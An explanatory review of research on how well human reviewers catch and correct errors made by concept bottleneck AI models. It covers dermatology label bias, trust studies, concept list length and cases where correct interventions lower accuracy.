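Biopsies are a better standard for scoring reviewers than stored concept labels, which can be systematically wrong. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) audited SkinCon, the collection of skin photographs labelled with 48 expert concepts. Among patients with the same disease, the labels recorded redness far less often on dark skin than on light skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17. At that ratio, if the labels showed redness in half of the light-skinned patients, they would show it in about 15% of the dark-skinned patients. A test that scored reviewers against these labels could penalise a dermatologist for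 correctly noting redness that the labels omit on dark skin. A model trained on the labels learned the same pattern, so its output might match the mistaken label.

The clinic can learn most of what it needs to know by measuring how many of the model's errors reviewers catch, how many correct decisions they overturn, how long they take, and whether the people affected can say what would change the outcome.

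A lender could test the last of these by showing volunteers a refusal explained in one vocabulary, then describing changes to the applicant's circumstances, such as a pay rise, one fewer change of job or less spending at pawn shops. The volunteers would say whether each change would have got the applicant the loan, and the lender would check their answers by running the changed application through the model. Some of the changes should make no difference to the decision, because otherwise a volunteer who always said yes would get every answer right. A group that receives no reasons would show how well people can predict the decisions using common sense alone.

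### An invented result

Suppose the model is wrong about 200 of 1,000 lesions, and the reviewers produce these results.

| | No reviewer | Expert terms | Lay terms | Model concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed (of 200) | 0 | 90 | 60 | 110 |
| Correct decisions overturned (of 800) | 0 | 40 | 64 | 120 |
| Correct at the end | 800 | 850 | 796 | 790 |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 85.0% | 79.6% | 79.0% |
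| Errors missed | 200 | 110 | 140 | 90 |
| Cost if a missed error counts five times as much | 1,000 | 590 | 764 | 570 |

Diagnoses were most accurate when reviewers used expert terms. With either of the other two vocabularies, they were slightly less accurate than if the clinic had accepted the model's diagnoses. Reviewers who used model concepts caught the most errors, but they also overturned decisions far more readily, and a little over half of their reversals were mistakes.

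The ranking changes if a missed error is five times as harmful as a wrongful reversal. The weighted total is then 110 × 5 + 40 = 590 for expert terms and 90 × 5 + 120 = 570 for model concepts. The totals are equal when the ratio is 4, so the choice depends on how much more harmful a missed error is, which cannot be determined by any experiment with reviewers.

The clinic also has to justify the ratio of 5, because a wrongful reversal leaves a wrong diagnosis just as a missed error does. The ratio would make sense if a second dermatologist checked every reversal and corrected most of the bad ones, while nobody rechecked the diagnoses that the first reviewer accepted. Without a second check, the clinic should count missed melanomas and unnecessary operations separately, whoever caused them.

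Chance could also explain some of the differences. Reviewers fixed 55% of the errors with model concepts and 45% with expert terms. With 200 errors per group, the standard error of that 10-point gap is about 5 percentage points, so the gap is only about twice its standard error. The uncertainty is larger if a few reviewers made all the judgements, since one careless person could shift the result.

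### Measuring over-trust

Reviewers miss some of a model's errors because they would have made the same mistake alone. They clearly over-trust the model only when they would have been right alone but accepted its wrong decision.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows why agreement with a wrong AI diagnosis isn't proof of blind trust. In a randomised trial, pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without an AI's help. The AI displayed a wrong diagnosis in 120 of the assisted readings, and the pathologist's final answer matched it in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the AI, and only the other 12 were changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

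Explanations can also make people more compliant without making them more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often with a neutrally worded explanation than with none. The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. A clinic that measured only how often reviewers agreed with the model might mistake the increased agreement for an improvement.

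### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) watched people correct a concept bottleneck model. Their first study had 12 participants, all doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs from SkinCon as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 of SkinCon's concepts and classified 70% of these photographs correctly. All participants could change the concept values with sliders, and half also saw heat maps.

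Seven of the 12 participants made corrections, 93 in all. The corrected concepts were mostly at least as accurate as the model's, but only 14 of the corrections changed the model's diagnosis, and its accuracy mostly did not improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model gives weight to different concepts from the ones people use. Participants who made corrections were 78.6% accurate in their own diagnoses, and those who made none were 78.0% accurate.

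With 12 participants, this result is compatible with corrections raising or lowering accuracy by about ten percentage points, so it cannot show that corrections are useless. It also cannot show that the AI helped, because nobody worked without it. Participants had no patient histories and only one photograph of each lesion.

The evidence of over-trust is weak too. When participants left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 81.8% of the time, well above its 70% accuracy. But people probably leave the concepts unchanged when the diagnosis looks right, so the model may have been more accurate on those photographs. In the 32 cases where participants corrected the concepts, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues report that agreement then rose to 78.1%, but this figure counts a match with any diagnosis the model gave for that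 case. Agreement with its final diagnosis was still 65.6%.

The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with a model that recommended moves. Its concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Furby and colleagues counted a move as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, so luck did not affect the score. They made a second, weaker model by training it on cards whose aces and sevens looked different. The strong model recommended the right move 98.9% of the time and the weak one 81.3%. Players used one of the two models and saw its recommendation alone, with concepts, with concepts they could change, or with changeable concepts and heat maps.

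Seeing concepts alongside recommendations improved players' accuracy. With the strong model, players who saw both were 91.0% accurate, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only recommendations. With the weak model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Correcting the concepts brought no significant further gain, and only 23 of the 52 players who could correct them tried.

Players who changed concepts became more likely to follow the model, but their accuracy improved only with the weak model. Furby and colleagues see a risk of over-trust in this. Over-trust could arise, for example, when a player who holds 16 tells the model he holds 12 and gets good advice for a hand he doesn't have.

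The paper's discussion of agreement also contains an error. It compares the rate at which players followed the models to accuracies of 99.8% and 96.4%, but these are the models' accuracies on the concepts. Players agreed with the weak model 74.6% of the time, about 7 points below its accuracy on moves, but using the 96.4% figure makes the gap 22 points. With the strong model, players would have done better to follow every recommendation, so trusting it too little hurt them more than trusting it too much.

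Neither study compared vocabularies. The dermatologists all had SkinCon's expert terms, and the players all had the same description of the cards.

### When corrections help

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) criticise the blackjack study for its small groups of 13 and for making players use a sliding scale for true-or-false concepts. Their two experiments had 705 participants in total and included a group without AI support. In one, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent using six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart by six visible features, such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

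| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

On this measure, showing people the concepts along with the model's answer helped little more than showing the answer alone, and the differences between the three kinds of AI support were not significant. But the concepts seemed to help people resist the model's mistakes about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw fixed concepts.

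Being able to change the concepts helped only with the sparrows. People were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed at least one concept and 79% of the others. For emails, changing concepts made no difference. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so in either experiment. Excluding them raises this group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the model's answer alone. The people who made changes may simply have been more motivated, though Bogani and colleagues note that excluding the others did not improve the results for emails.

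One explanation is that the bird concepts were clearer. When two of the researchers labelled the test items independently, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts and 74% of the email concepts. If so, designers can use an inexpensive test of agreement to identify terms that people may be unable to use for corrections. But the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, most people have more practice with emails than with sparrows.

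Even with the clearer concepts, people changed only 33% of the wrong values, along with 5% of the right ones, so a designer can't assume that reviewers will correct every mistake they can see. In an exploratory analysis, there was also weak evidence that people who could see the bird concepts but not change them were more likely to reject a correct answer when more of its concepts were wrong.

### How many concepts people can use

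Designers often limit the list to 32 concepts. The figure comes from *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a study of 125 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of scenes, marked which concepts were present, and guessed which of four answers the model had given. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each answer instead of concepts.

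| Shown | Present concepts that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct guesses of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People took more than twice as long with 32 concepts as with 8, and did not predict the model any better. The limit of 32 comes from a separate question about preferences. Participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the model's answers more often. The most popular choice was 16, and 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, while only 6% chose 64. So 32 is roughly the most concepts that people would accept, and their ability to recognise concepts had already fallen by that length. Ramaswamy and colleagues also warn that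 a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list than the public would.

Later user studies have mostly limited the number of concepts without testing the limit. Bogani and colleagues used six to keep the task manageable, and Furby and colleagues put theirs in a scrollable list. Neither study varied the number, so it is still unclear how it affects people who have to catch errors.

A short list has its own cost, because it may not contain enough information for the decision. *DermKG* (2026) measured this for SkinCon. Its 3,230 labelled lesions have only 813 different combinations of the 48 concepts, and many combinations occur with several diseases. If ten lesions share a combination, and six are psoriasis and four are eczema, a system that sees only the concepts can get at most six right. Across the whole collection, such a system could name the correct disease at most 38.9% of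 the time. Reviewers could correct every concept perfectly and still not get past that limit. (Broad categories of disease are easier.)

However, a system can compute its decision from 100 concepts and show the reviewer only the eight that matter most for the case. The reviewer could then miss a wrong value among the other 92. The clinic can test for this by planting an error in a hidden concept and recording how many reviewers open the full list.

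### When a correct value makes the answer worse

Most of the evidence that corrections help comes from simulations, and some of these make correction easier than it would be in practice. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that "human intervention" raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points, but a program made these interventions by adding the top concept for the correct answer to each image's description. A real reviewer could do that only if they already knew the answer.

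*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that shows when even perfect corrections fail. It consists of pictures of two types of cartoon robots, Glorps and Drents, distinguished by a rule based on body parts, such as the shape of the feet. Because the researchers wrote the rule, they could test what happened when they gave a model the right concepts or a flawed list. An ordinary network without concepts was right 88% of the time.

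| Source of the concepts | Accuracy before corrections | After up to one correction per robot | After correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| A list people might make from a limited sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by a machine | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| Single words chosen by a machine | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.4% |

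The first two rows are for a standard concept bottleneck model, and the last three are for a variant that uses CLIP instead of people to label the concepts. In every row, the researchers made corrections only for robots whose classification seemed likely to change. In the last three rows, the corrections made the model worse even though all of them were accurate.

The cause was leakage. The exact concept scores carry extra information, and any correction erases it. To confirm this, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own scores to yes or no, which changed none of its answers about the concepts. For the concepts written by a language model, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 7.8 points, the same drop as when they inserted the true values. A designer can run this check before recruiting reviewers. If accuracy drops, reviewers' corrections are likely to do harm too.

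The list made from a limited sample was incomplete. The training sample contained only six of the ten kinds of feet, so the list had no entry for the other four, which 40% of the test robots had. Corrections made the standard model more accurate, but still less accurate than the network without concepts. With every concept corrected, it was right about 77% of the robots with unlisted feet and 92% of the rest. Three more elaborate designs, which let extra information bypass the concepts, did not overcome the gap either, and a few corrections made some of them less accurate. An expert list based on one clinic's patients could fail in the same way at another clinic.

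Reviewers also make mistakes. A simulated expert who judged each concept correctly 80% of the time raised the standard model's accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% when limited to one correction per robot. With unlimited corrections, accuracy reached only 86.0%, presumably because the expert overwrote values that were already right. A language model that was also right about 80% of the concepts gave slightly worse results than no corrections. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A reviewer's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much her corrections will help, so a test should record accuracy for each concept.

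The benchmark's second task, checking completed Sudoku grids, offers a way to count reviewers' time. The system decides the easy grids itself and asks a person to check particular concepts (rows, columns or blocks) on the others. The work saved is the share of grids the system decides minus the average share of concepts a person checks. On blurred images, the standard model saved 58.8% of the work without help and 66.6% with up to three checks per uncertain grid. Allowing unlimited checks let it decide more grids but saved no more work.

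Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar contrast on Derm7pt, a collection of skin images with seven dermoscopic concepts, although skin lesions are much more complex than cartoon robots. Correcting all the concepts raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% when clinicians had labelled them. With machine labels, correcting up to two concepts lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 60.0%, and correcting all of them brought it to 68.8%. This is good evidence for having clinicians label the data. It is weaker evidence about whose words to use, because the two models differed in who had labelled the concepts.

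### No direct test of the three vocabularies

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to expert, lay or model vocabularies and counted the errors they caught. Chanda and colleagues compared explanations in expert terms with no explanation at all. Bogani and colleagues compared levels of support, but used only one vocabulary for each task.

Studies of concepts that models discover for themselves mostly test whether people can recognise them. *ConEx* (2026) asked 58 people whether they could recognise a concept from pictures and measured how similar their descriptions were. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people named concepts and picked out the image that did not belong. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asks people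 to predict a model's output, but it only compares discovery methods and does not include expert or lay terms. People may easily recognise a concept but not notice when the model misapplies it.

The wider research on when people should rely on AI includes few professionals. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third used a simulated AI. Their findings may apply to lay people such as loan applicants, but probably not to professionals such as dermatologists.

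One likely reason for the gap is the number of reviewers such a test needs. Bogani and colleagues calculated that they needed about 85 people per group to detect a small effect with ten items each. With groups of that size, testing three vocabularies against two comparison groups would take 425 reviewers, more dermatologists than most clinics could recruit. Language models can help to screen out poor vocabularies first. *ConSim* (2025) uses them in place of people to test whether explanations make a model predictable, and describes the results as an approximation that can justify a later study with humans. Simulated respondents reproduce little of the variety in human concepts, so they are better at identifying a very poor vocabulary than at choosing between two good ones.

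Several hospitals could run a trial together and have each dermatologist review far more than ten lesions. The trial would then need fewer reviewers, though not proportionally fewer, because reviewers differ from one another. The hospitals could also continue the random assignment after launch, at least between vocabularies that had passed the earlier checks, and compare each group's decisions with biopsy results as they arrive. They would have to biopsy or follow up some of the lesions that reviewers called harmless, because otherwise melanomas missed by both the model and the reviewer would not be counted.
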